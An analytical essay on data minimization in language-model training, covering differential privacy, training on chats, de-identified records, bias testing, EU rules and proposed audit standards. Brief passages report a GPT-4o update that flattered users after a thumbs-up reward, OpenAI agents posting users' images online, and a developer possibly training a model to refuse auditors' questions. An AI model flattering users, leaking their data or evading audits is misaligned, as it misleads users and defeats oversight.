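No privately pretrained language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have appeared by late 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its pretraining example is VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), an audit from November, also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1,600 times as many parameters as VaultGemma. On this evidence, a regulator could hardly call private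 pretraining an equally effective alternative for a frontier model.

### People who appear in many documents

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Google's software split long documents into several sequences, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of sequences about someone grows. For k sequences, the standard conversion multiplies ε by k and raises δ to

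δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With VaultGemma's values, seven sequences can together make a result e^14, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. At 13 sequences, the δ for the group exceeds 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. A more exact calculation might extend the guarantee somewhat, but hardly enough to cover someone who appears on hundreds of pages. The mathematics therefore no longer rules out the model revealing that person's data, although the model may never do so.

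Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

Google sampled about a million training passages and gave its differentially private model, VaultGemma, 50 tokens of each. The model never reproduced the next 50. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in The Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for contact details in 200 simple prompts. Two responses contained information matching a real person, though the researchers couldn't confirm that it came from the training data.

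A developer could make the person the protected unit instead. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) covers this approach for fine-tuning. It suits data from user accounts, where the developer knows which records belong to the same person, but web pages aren't labeled that way. To protect Keller, a developer would have to link the club's notice to her race results, her school's staff page and any article that describes her without naming her. Doing this for everyone would create a database of people far more intrusive than the original crawl.

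Protecting every person equally would also keep the model from learning who leads a country, because all the pages about a prime minister would count as one record. Protecting sequences avoids this by letting the model learn what many pages repeat. But how often a fact appears is a poor guide to whether it is private. The victim of a notorious crime may appear in thousands of sequences, and the mayor of a small town in only a few.

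## What user conversations and sensitive records add

Chatbot conversations are usually personal data because the developer can link them to an account. They can also reveal more than a web page does. If Maria Keller asks an assistant whether she can train for a half-marathon while changing her multiple sclerosis medication, she might mention her symptoms, doses and fear of losing her job, none of which the running club published. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that people often tell a chatbot the context of a sensitive fact as well as the fact itself.

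### Which conversations developers train on

King and colleagues examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker than for the others, because the researchers found nothing about this in its written policies and relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

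Anthropic, the last of the six to change its rules, had previously trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. On 28 August 2025, it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that users of its free and paid consumer plans would have to accept or refuse training by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, while King and colleagues class it as a switch to an opt-out. Anthropic stores new and resumed chats for five years if users allow training, and keeps the earlier 30-day limit if they refuse.

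*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations in late 2026 unless users opted out. The table combines the Stanford findings from 2025 with the developers' own 2026 pages, where available.

| Developer | When it trains on consumer chats | How long it keeps them | Treatment of personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
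| Anthropic | If the user allows it, with an exception for safety | 5 years, or 30 days without permission | Filters or obscures sensitive data |
| Google, 2026 | If the Keep Activity setting is on | 18 months by default, up to 3 years after human review | Disconnects chats from accounts before outside review |
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | Indefinitely, as of 2025 | Takes steps to reduce personal information |
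| Microsoft, 2025 | Unless the user opts out | Not indefinitely | Removes names, contact details and sensitive data |
| Meta, 2025 | By default, with no clear opt-out | Indefinitely | No stated commitment |
| Amazon, 2025 | By default, according to the interface notice | Indefinitely | No stated commitment |

The settings have exceptions. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). It excludes incognito chats and files in connected services, but not text that a user copies from those files into a conversation. Google keeps chats seen by human reviewers even after the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. With Keep Activity off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, unless the user submits feedback. That feedback includes up to 24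 hours of earlier conversation.

Opting out of training at OpenAI applies only to new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI also says there that it reduces the personal information in its training data, but does not explain how or how well this works.

The rules for training on health data can be hard to understand. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says the company will not train its foundation models on connected medical records or on conversations that use them. OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* also excludes the records, but it allows training on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. A user's question about a scan in their connected records would therefore be excluded under the first page but might be used for training under the second.

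Children's chats are another weak point. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft does not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, Anthropic does not accept users under 18, and Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in. The other three companies accept teenagers and describe no separate treatment of their chats, so the researchers infer that these companies probably train on them too.

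Business customers usually get stronger protection than consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business chats from training by default, which shows that a developer can run a competitive service without training on every user's chats. The developer might still need consumer chats, though, since those may supply what a model would otherwise have learned from business chats.

Storing conversations for training creates risks even if the model memorizes nothing. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites in 53 cases. The links were unlisted, and the images came from users who had not opted out of training. Neither deduplication nor differential privacy would have helped these users, because the images leaked from OpenAI's internal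 systems and not from a model's parameters.

### How much conversations improve a model

None of the six developers appears to have published an ablation comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without consumer chats. OpenAI writes that conversations improve its models' general capabilities, and Anthropic expects them to help with coding, analysis and reasoning, but neither company gives a figure in these announcements. Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using chats to improve its models, so it has to show that this use is necessary. An ablation would be the most direct evidence.

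InstructGPT is the best-known early experiment with real user requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's API, along with some written by paid workers. They removed personal information from the training requests and took at most 200 from each customer. Workers wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000. The researchers used a third set of about 31,000 requests for reinforcement learning.

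People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT also won 73.4 percent of comparisons against a common baseline. Versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, won 29.8 percent and 26.8 percent respectively.

Much of this gap may come from the paid answers and rankings rather than the customers' requests. The test requests also came from the same service as the customers' requests, which favored the model trained on that kind of request. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer gains a lot from knowing what people ask for, and that it can learn this from tens of thousands of requests with personal information removed.

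That number matters for the necessity test. King and colleagues cite a figure of 700 million ChatGPT users in August 2025. If 1 percent agreed to training and each contributed one conversation, OpenAI would have 7 million conversations, about 90 times the size of the three InstructGPT datasets combined. But people who agree may ask different things from people who refuse, and the data might cover rare languages poorly. A developer could correct for this by inviting more people from underrepresented groups, which is less intrusive than enrolling everyone by default.

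Training on public collections of chats has given mixed results. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on these conversations scored about 6.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with about 6.3 for Meta's chat version. OpenAI's models wrote the answers, so the Llama model learned from a stronger model as well as from real users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' follow-up complaints improved results on MT-Bench but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

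The clearest measured gain comes from a much narrower task. The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025, the company described training on these reactions. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75 points, a rejected one cost 0.25, and making no suggestion scored zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

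so the model should speak up only when p is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. It is difficult to see how invented data could fully replace such reactions. But the useful signal is a yes or no about a piece of code, and the developer needs to know little about the person who gave it.

Training on user reactions can also make a model worse, so more user data does not always make a model more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept this tendency in check.

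### Training on tasks that a program can check

Much recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from post-training that uses no conversations. The developer gives the model a problem, has it write several solutions and runs a program that compares each answer with the known one or tests the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem:

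A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training favors or discourages that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A_i is then about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If the model always solves a problem, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from it.

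DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The problems and checks require no information about living people, although the pretrained model had already learned from web text.

This makes reasoning a poor justification for training on ordinary consumer chats. Coding, which Anthropic mentions, is a more plausible one, because real coding sessions contain vague instructions, half-finished projects and changes of mind that a set of test problems lacks. The developer would still have to show that sessions from volunteers or paid programmers would not work as well.

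Conversations probably matter more for skills that no program can check. For example, an assistant has to notice that Keller's question about medication is partly about her job, which it can't learn from exam problems. Paid workers can act out such conversations, but they may not know how people phrase things when they are frightened. This is the strongest case for using real chats, though these chats are also the most sensitive.

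### Training on de-identified medical records

*Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2022) is a rare controlled test of what a model loses when identifiers are removed from its training data. The researchers prepared three versions of a large collection of Swedish patient records: one unaltered, one in which software replaced sensitive words with realistic substitutes, and one in which it deleted every sentence containing them. They continued training a general Swedish model on each version and compared the results on six clinical tasks.

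De-identification did not lower performance, even when it removed whole sentences. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) also replaced identifiers in the examples used to train models for particular tasks, and the models again remained useful.

These are small models that classify text or find terms in it rather than write answers. A frontier model might be more sensitive to errors, such as when the software mistakes a drug for a surname. But the result makes sense medically, because a patient's name rarely helps with diagnosis. Dates and ages more often matter. Shifting every date in a record by the same number of days preserves the intervals between treatments, which deleting the dates would destroy.

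The clinical content itself seems valuable. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 models on three tasks that involved reading hospital notes. Small models trained on clinical text clearly outperformed much larger general models that were given only instructions or a few examples. Today's general models are far stronger, so the advantage may have shrunk. The clinical text came largely from a public American collection that hospitals had already de-identified, so the experiment is evidence for using medical records but not patients' names.

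Developers can obtain such records in very large numbers. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on the de-identified histories of 118 million patients, which contain 115 billion events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results. On 78 prediction tasks, the models generally matched or beat systems built for each task.

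These histories may still be personal data under the GDPR after names are removed, because a rare diagnosis, two births and an operation may together fit only one person in a region. The clinical studies therefore show that direct identifiers are unnecessary for these tasks, but not that a model can learn medicine without personal data.

### When testing for discrimination needs sensitive data

Limiting the use of sensitive data can hide harm to the people it concerns. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software did not use race, but it predicted each patient's future costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses, the software rated them as less in need. Correcting this would have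 raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent of the total selected.

The researchers found the problem only because they had patients' race and health records. If the hospital had deleted race to minimize data, the software would have made the same decisions and nobody could have measured the difference.

Such a test needs far less data than training does. Suppose a model misses a disease in 10 percent of patients from one group and 15 percent from another. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 680 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the smaller group makes up 2 percent of patients, a random sample would need about 34,000 people to include 680 from that group. A hospital that already records ethnicity can select 680 from each group instead, so using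 one more sensitive fact about each patient can reduce the number of medical records in the test.

Invented cases are a less intrusive alternative for some tests. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended different care for some groups. For example, they suggested mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients far more often than doctors considered appropriate. Because the researchers assigned the identities themselves, they didn't need to collect anyone's actual sexuality or ethnicity.

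Testing models on altered cases finds those that react to a label. It can miss the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, which came from real differences in spending and needed no label. Developers should therefore start with altered cases and use real sensitive data to look for bias that those cases can't reveal.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data "exceptionally", despite the GDPR's general ban, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

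- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
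- The provider records why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not suffice.

The permission covers testing and correction, so a developer can't use it to justify including health data in a general training set. In this version, it also applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk merely because someone could build a medical tool on it. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a, extending it to other AI systems and models, and lowering the standard from strict necessity to necessity. The permission's scope and necessity standard are therefore the points to check in the Act's current consolidated text.

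### How filters can remove minority groups

Filters meant to protect people can also remove text by or about them from the training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the list of banned words that C4's creators used to exclude obscene pages. Using a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect, it found that the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many contained nothing offensive.

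A crude privacy filter could repeat this mistake. If it deleted every page that combined a name with a word for a religion, an illness or a sexual orientation, it would remove some dangerous disclosures along with much of what minority groups publish about their own lives. It would delete a page by a Muslim women's running group but might keep one about a Methodist choir because the author never mentions religion. The remaining text would describe these groups mostly in other people's words.

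Editing a page does less damage than deleting it, but the protection has to work equally well for everyone. Uppala tested OpenAI's masking filter and found that it scored much lower on names in Farsi and Ukrainian than on names in English. The filter may remove less text for people with such names but leave them more exposed.

To find out whether a filter removes more text from some groups than from others, a developer has to estimate the dialect, ethnicity or religion of the people who wrote the pages, which can itself create special category data. The developer can limit the intrusion by using a small sample, storing only totals for each group and deleting the individual labels. Asking volunteers to describe themselves would be better still, although a few thousand volunteers can't represent every community on the web.

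## What measurable minimization standards could require

Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines set a numerical standard for data minimization. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions that would supply one, but tested them on models with a single task, such as predicting how someone will rate a film. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success, so a regulator would probably need several standards.

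### Formal definitions of minimization

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose a rule for when a company should stop collecting. With very little data, a model performs badly. It then improves steadily as the data grows, until more data brings almost no benefit. They argue that collecting personal data in this last phase is hard to justify as necessary. Under their rule, the company stops once

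dσ/dn ≤ t

Here σ is the model's performance, n is the amount of data, and t is the smallest gain per data point that justifies collecting more. The company applies the rule in four steps.

1. Collect a small batch, for example 2 percent of the available data.
2. Train the model on samples of different sizes and measure its performance on data set aside for testing.
3. Fit a curve to the results, with a separate power law for each phase.
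4. Stop if the slope has fallen below t, and otherwise collect another batch.

In one test on ratings of local businesses, the procedure stopped collection at 41 percent of the available ratings, and the ideal stopping point was 42 percent. Fitting a single power law would have extended collection to 62 percent, because it extrapolates the steep gains of the middle phase too far.

A language model's developer would first have to choose t, the smallest improvement that justifies adding more data. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, adding a trillion tokens to a corpus of 15 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.0016. If t is 0.01 per trillion tokens, the developer should stop at about 3.5 trillion tokens, and if t is 0.001, at about 21 trillion. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest asking users or choosing a t so small that users notice no difference. But a programmer and a patient with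 a rare disease would notice different things. The developer would therefore also have to decide which performance curve to apply t to, since a model's scores in school science may level off long before its knowledge of rare diseases does.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, look for the smallest dataset that keeps a model's performance. They treat the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and use B to mark the entries to keep:

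minimize ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α

Data minimization can be written as an optimization problem: keep the fewest table entries, ‖B‖₁, such that J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α. Here J(θ_B) is the loss of a model trained on the kept entries, J(θ) is the loss of a model trained on the whole table, and α is the largest acceptable increase. Solving this exactly is impractical, so researchers used approximations. On records of 11,162 bank customers, they could keep just 18.75 percent of the data while accuracy fell by only 2 percent.

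Many different datasets can satisfy this definition. Ganesh and colleagues ran one algorithm five times, keeping a quarter of the bank data each time, and no two results overlapped by more than 25.51 percent. That is about the overlap expected from random selection. So although the model needed a certain amount of data, hardly any particular entry was necessary.

The smallest dataset is also not necessarily the most private. In images of handwritten digits, most of the algorithms could discard about four-fifths of the data and still leave nearly every record identifiable to someone with a copy of the originals. Also penalizing features that single people out cut this risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

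Another problem with applying the definition to a web-trained model is that the developer must collect all the data and train on it to find J(θ). If a regulator set α at 0.002, the developer could discard about 8 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, according to the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. The developer could meet that standard by discarding spam and keeping every biography.

Some minimization methods don't cover training. In *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) replace exact inputs with ranges until a model's accuracy falls to a chosen limit. A bank could then ask a loan applicant for an age range instead of a date of birth. The method covers only the data people provide when the finished model makes a prediction about them.

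*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found no standard way to evaluate minimization and no agreement on how to weigh usefulness against privacy. It distinguishes six points at which someone could gain access to the data. The table applies these points to a chatbot trained on web text and adds possible measures.

| Point of access | What someone could see there | Possible measure |
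|---|---|---|
| Collected training data | The pages in the crawl | Types of source excluded |
| Processed training data | The text after filtering and masking | Identifiers remaining |
| Stored data | Archived crawls and chats | Amount and retention time |
| Trained model | Whatever prompting can recover | Extraction rate |
| Collected user input | What a user types | Outside the scope of training |
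| Processed user input | The same text after filtering | Outside the scope of training |

Their framework works best for cases like a hospital collecting its patients' records. When public data is enough for the task, the framework includes no particular data owner, although Staab and colleagues recognize that the law can still protect such data. Maria Keller would therefore not appear in an analysis of a model trained on the running club's notice. The framework still shows why one number is not enough, since a developer can reduce what its model reveals without collecting less data.

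### Testing whether a category is necessary

A necessity ablation tests whether a model needs a category of personal data. The developer removes the category from the training text, trains a model on the rest and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full text. The result is the difference between their benchmark scores, like the data compliance gap that Fan and colleagues measured for websites that block AI crawlers.

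The regulator should set the categories of text and the tests in advance, with at least one test for each purpose the developer claims. The developer then trains one model with a category and one without it, replacing the removed text with the next-best pages so that both models train on the same number of tokens. It repeats the comparison at three or more model sizes and uses the results to estimate the gap in test performance at full size.

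Each comparison needs several training runs of each version because results vary by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a gap smaller than about 0.8 points between single runs of two versions could easily be chance. That threshold falls to about 0.5 points with three runs of each version and to about 0.3 with ten.

The regulator also has to decide how large a gap makes a category necessary, and who loses if the result is unclear. The GDPR requires the developer to demonstrate compliance. A reasonable rule would therefore let a developer keep a category only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap is above a minimum, such as 0.5 points. This would give the developer a reason to run precise experiments. If the regulator had to prove the category unnecessary, noisy experiments would help the developer.

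The main weakness is the projection to full size. Categories can also substitute for one another, and testing combinations quickly becomes expensive, since even ten categories have 45 possible pairs.

### Counting the identifiers that remain

A second standard could limit the number of private people's identifiers per million tokens in the final training text. Auditors would measure this by reading random passages in full, not just text that software had flagged.

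Finding nothing in a sample doesn't prove that nothing remains. If a share p of all passages contains an identifier, the chance of finding none in n random passages is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If auditors read 3,000 passages and find no identifiers, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one passage in 1,000 contains any. If each passage is 1,000 tokens long, that limit is about one affected passage per million tokens, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could still have 15 million of them. If the auditors found five affected passages, the upper limit would rise to about 10.5/3,000, or one in 290.

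Reading 3,000 passages at three minutes each takes 150 hours. Lowering the limit to one passage in a million would take 150,000 hours. Readers also miss some identifiers, so the audit should include passages with planted ones to measure how often this happens. If readers find only 90 percent of the planted identifiers, the limit rises to about 3/(0.9n), where n is the number of passages read.

It is unclear what rate of identifiers per million tokens would be low enough. A regulator could start with the rate that a freely available masking tool achieves on the same text, since a developer can hardly call that infeasible. The regulator should also require developers to report the total number of identifiers, because adding clean text lowers the rate without removing anyone's data. For example, a developer with 1 billion identifiers in 10 trillion tokens has a rate of 100 per million, and could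 halve it by adding 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text that contains no identifiers.

Identifier counts also miss people a text describes but doesn't name. Auditors should also record whether someone could identify a person from the rest of the passage, although readers will sometimes disagree.

### Excluding types of source

A standard could also require developers to exclude certain types of website, such as people-search sites. A developer would block these sites in its crawler, remove their pages from ready-made datasets and document both steps. The measure would be the number of tokens from each type of source before and after exclusion. An auditor could then compile a separate list of such sites and search the corpus for them.

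This is the only one of the four standards that can reduce collection itself. Developers already exclude some websites to protect copyright. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude. A regulator could publish a comparable list of websites that mainly sell or display private people's details.

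Someone has to decide which types of site belong on the list, and excluding a few obvious ones may not be enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed some categories of website, including pornographic and dark web sites, from the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones still found the collection overbroad, noting that the data included social media and discussion forums, which can contain information about health conditions, political views and children.

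But forums also contain much of the text in which people give advice and describe their lives. Exclusion works best for sites with little other content, and it won't remove personal data scattered across ordinary pages like the running club's.

### Measuring what the model reveals

An extraction rate is the share of tests in which a model reveals a real person's details. Some developers already publish related figures, as Google did for VaultGemma and the Apertus team did for its models. Those figures come from tests on text in general, so a privacy standard would need a version of the tests for personal information.

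An auditor with access to the corpus could sample private identifiers from it and test whether the model completes them, as Subramani and colleagues did. A more realistic test would give the model only a person's name and town. The developer could also plant records of fictional people before training, as Zhao and colleagues did with invented patients, and test whether the model reproduces them without using anyone's real data.

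The threshold has to account for repeated attempts. If a model reveals a phone number in 0.1 percent of attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once, though they may not know which answer is right. The auditor also has to allow for correct guesses.

A low extraction rate shows only that the auditor's methods recovered little training data. Someone may later find a better attack, or remove a chatbot's trained refusals if its weights are public. Auditors should therefore test the model before and after post-training.

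### A worked audit of people-search sites

People-search sites compile private individuals' addresses, phone numbers and relatives into searchable profiles. The following example uses invented numbers to apply all four standards to these sites.

A developer plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs. The model's stated purposes are writing code, translating, summarizing documents, explaining science and answering questions about public affairs. The regulator defines the category as websites whose main function is looking up private people, which leaves out staff pages, obituaries and encyclopedias.

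The developer finds 550 such websites in its corpus, which supply 20 million pages and 12 billion tokens. Auditors read 300 of the pages and find an average of 14 private identifiers on each, which implies 280 million across all 20 million pages. They estimate that the whole corpus contains 4 billion, so these websites hold about 7 percent of the identifiers in 0.12 percent of the text.

The developer then trains models with 0.4, 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, each on 100 tokens per parameter. It makes three versions of each model: one trained on the full corpus, one without the category, and one without the category but with invented address records added. Training each version three times takes 27 runs and about 3.5 percent of the compute for the full-size model. The table shows how many points the models lose without the category.

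| Test | 0.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 6 billion | Projected to full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over stated purposes | 0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Reading and formatting addresses | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| The same, with invented addresses added | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | 0.2 ± 0.9 |

The projections assume that the gap changes linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their margins are wider than those of the measurements because the full-size run uses nearly 300 times as much compute as the largest test run.

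The developer has not shown a gap above the 0.5-point minimum for the stated purposes. It has a plausible case for keeping the sites to teach the model about addresses, which matter for translating letters and writing software. But invented addresses close the gap in address knowledge almost completely, so the developer has a less intrusive alternative and should exclude the sites.

To check the exclusion, an auditor compiles a separate list of 100 people-search sites and finds pages from four of them still in the corpus. The developer removes these too. Reading random passages would be a poor way to find any remaining profiles, because they were rare even before the exclusion. Finding none in 3,000 passages would give an upper limit of 0.1 percent of the text, barely less than the original 0.12 percent.

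The auditor instead runs a detector that recognizes 98 percent of known profiles. It flags 100,000 pages, and the auditor checks a sample of them by hand and finds that a fifth are real profiles. This implies about 20,000 real profiles among the flagged pages and about 400 more that the detector missed. Together they make up roughly 0.1 percent of the original 20 million.

For the extraction test, the auditor selects 2,000 people from the deleted profiles and prompts the 6-billion-parameter models for each person's street. The model trained on the full corpus gives the right street for 60 people, and the model trained without the category does so for nine. To estimate lucky guesses, the auditor compares each of the second model's answers with the street of someone else in the same town and finds seven matches. That is only two fewer than its correct answers, so this test detects almost nothing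 extractable from the model trained on the smaller corpus.

Larger models memorize more, so the auditor repeats the test on the finished full-size model. The model answers correctly about 22 people. The developer traces most of these answers to property-tax records, which the regulator's definition had left out, so property-tax websites become the next category to test.

### Objections to the standards

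Developers might design their systems to score well rather than to protect people. Shanmugam and colleagues warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. It could also propose broad categories, choose tests that favor its data or train the model to refuse the auditor's questions. A regulator can prevent some of this by setting the categories itself and keeping the test questions secret. Using several standards also helps, because diluting a corpus with synthetic text lowers the identifier rate but not necessarily the extraction rate. A regulator would still find it hard to prove that a developer deliberately chose a design that needs a lot of personal data.

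Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. With the model sizes in the example, testing ten categories would take about 13 percent of the compute for the full-size run, even without testing any substitutes. A small company may also be unable to afford enough runs for a clear result, so it could lose useful data under a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. But many small developers train on the same public datasets, so one organization could audit each dataset and publish the results. The regulator could require full ablations only from developers with very large training budgets.

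Companies also treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret, but they can publish an identifier rate or a performance gap without publishing the data itself. Regulators can check the underlying evidence confidentially. In the Canadian investigation, they interviewed OpenAI employees and obtained the results of its internal evaluations. A complete list of source websites would reveal more to competitors, although website owners can already see which crawlers visit their sites.

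Small experiments may underestimate how much a frontier model's performance depends on the deleted text, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Curve fitting can also overestimate the value of data, as a single power law did for additional business ratings. Comparing results at several sizes reduces both risks but can't rule out an ability that appears only at full size.

A regulator could treat an ablation result as valid for one generation of models and require a new test for the next. For important categories, the developer could also train two copies of the full-size model through the last tenth of pretraining, one with the category and one without, and compare them. If an excluded category turned out to be necessary, the developer could add it to the next model. Including an unnecessary category is harder to correct, because personal data is difficult to remove from a trained model.

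### What current rules already require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, but not a measure of minimization. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

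| Required information | Limit as evidence of minimization |
|---|---|
| Amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | Halving a corpus from 30 to 15 trillion tokens changes nothing |
| The top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content | Small sites such as the running club's are unlikely to appear |
| Names of large public datasets | "Common Crawl" covers billions of pages |
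| Whether the provider used user data, and from which products | No number of users or conversations |
| Measures to remove illegal content | No results of filtering for personal data |

The Commission expects the summaries to help people exercise their data protection rights. But the template does not require a count of personal data, and it lets providers describe some unnamed datasets only in general terms. The Commission leaves it to other laws, including the GDPR, to determine whether a provider collected its data lawfully.

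Frontier developers have disclosed little even within these limits. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but gives no figures for the filtering. Where the template requires domain names, the summary lists types of site, such as research repositories, document-sharing services and community sites. OpenAI also reported that it had trained the model on interactions with its other services, including ChatGPT, but not on interactions with the model itself.

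Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed 242 measures for grading public training summaries on transparency and usefulness. The project grew from five summaries in January 2026 to 80 by early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while two small models from Pleias received an A+ for both. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled.

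These grades measure the quality of the documents rather than how little personal data the developer used. A developer could train on every people-search site and still receive a high grade for listing them clearly, though the list would at least let outsiders object.

Open Future (2024), a European policy organization, proposed a stricter template that would list the top 5 percent of domains, or 100,000 domains, for each type of data, with weights showing how much text came from each site. The Commission can revise its template in light of experience, so it could add such a list, along with the number of identifiers left after filtering and the extraction rate. Necessity ablations would be harder to fit into a template meant to be simple and nontechnical.

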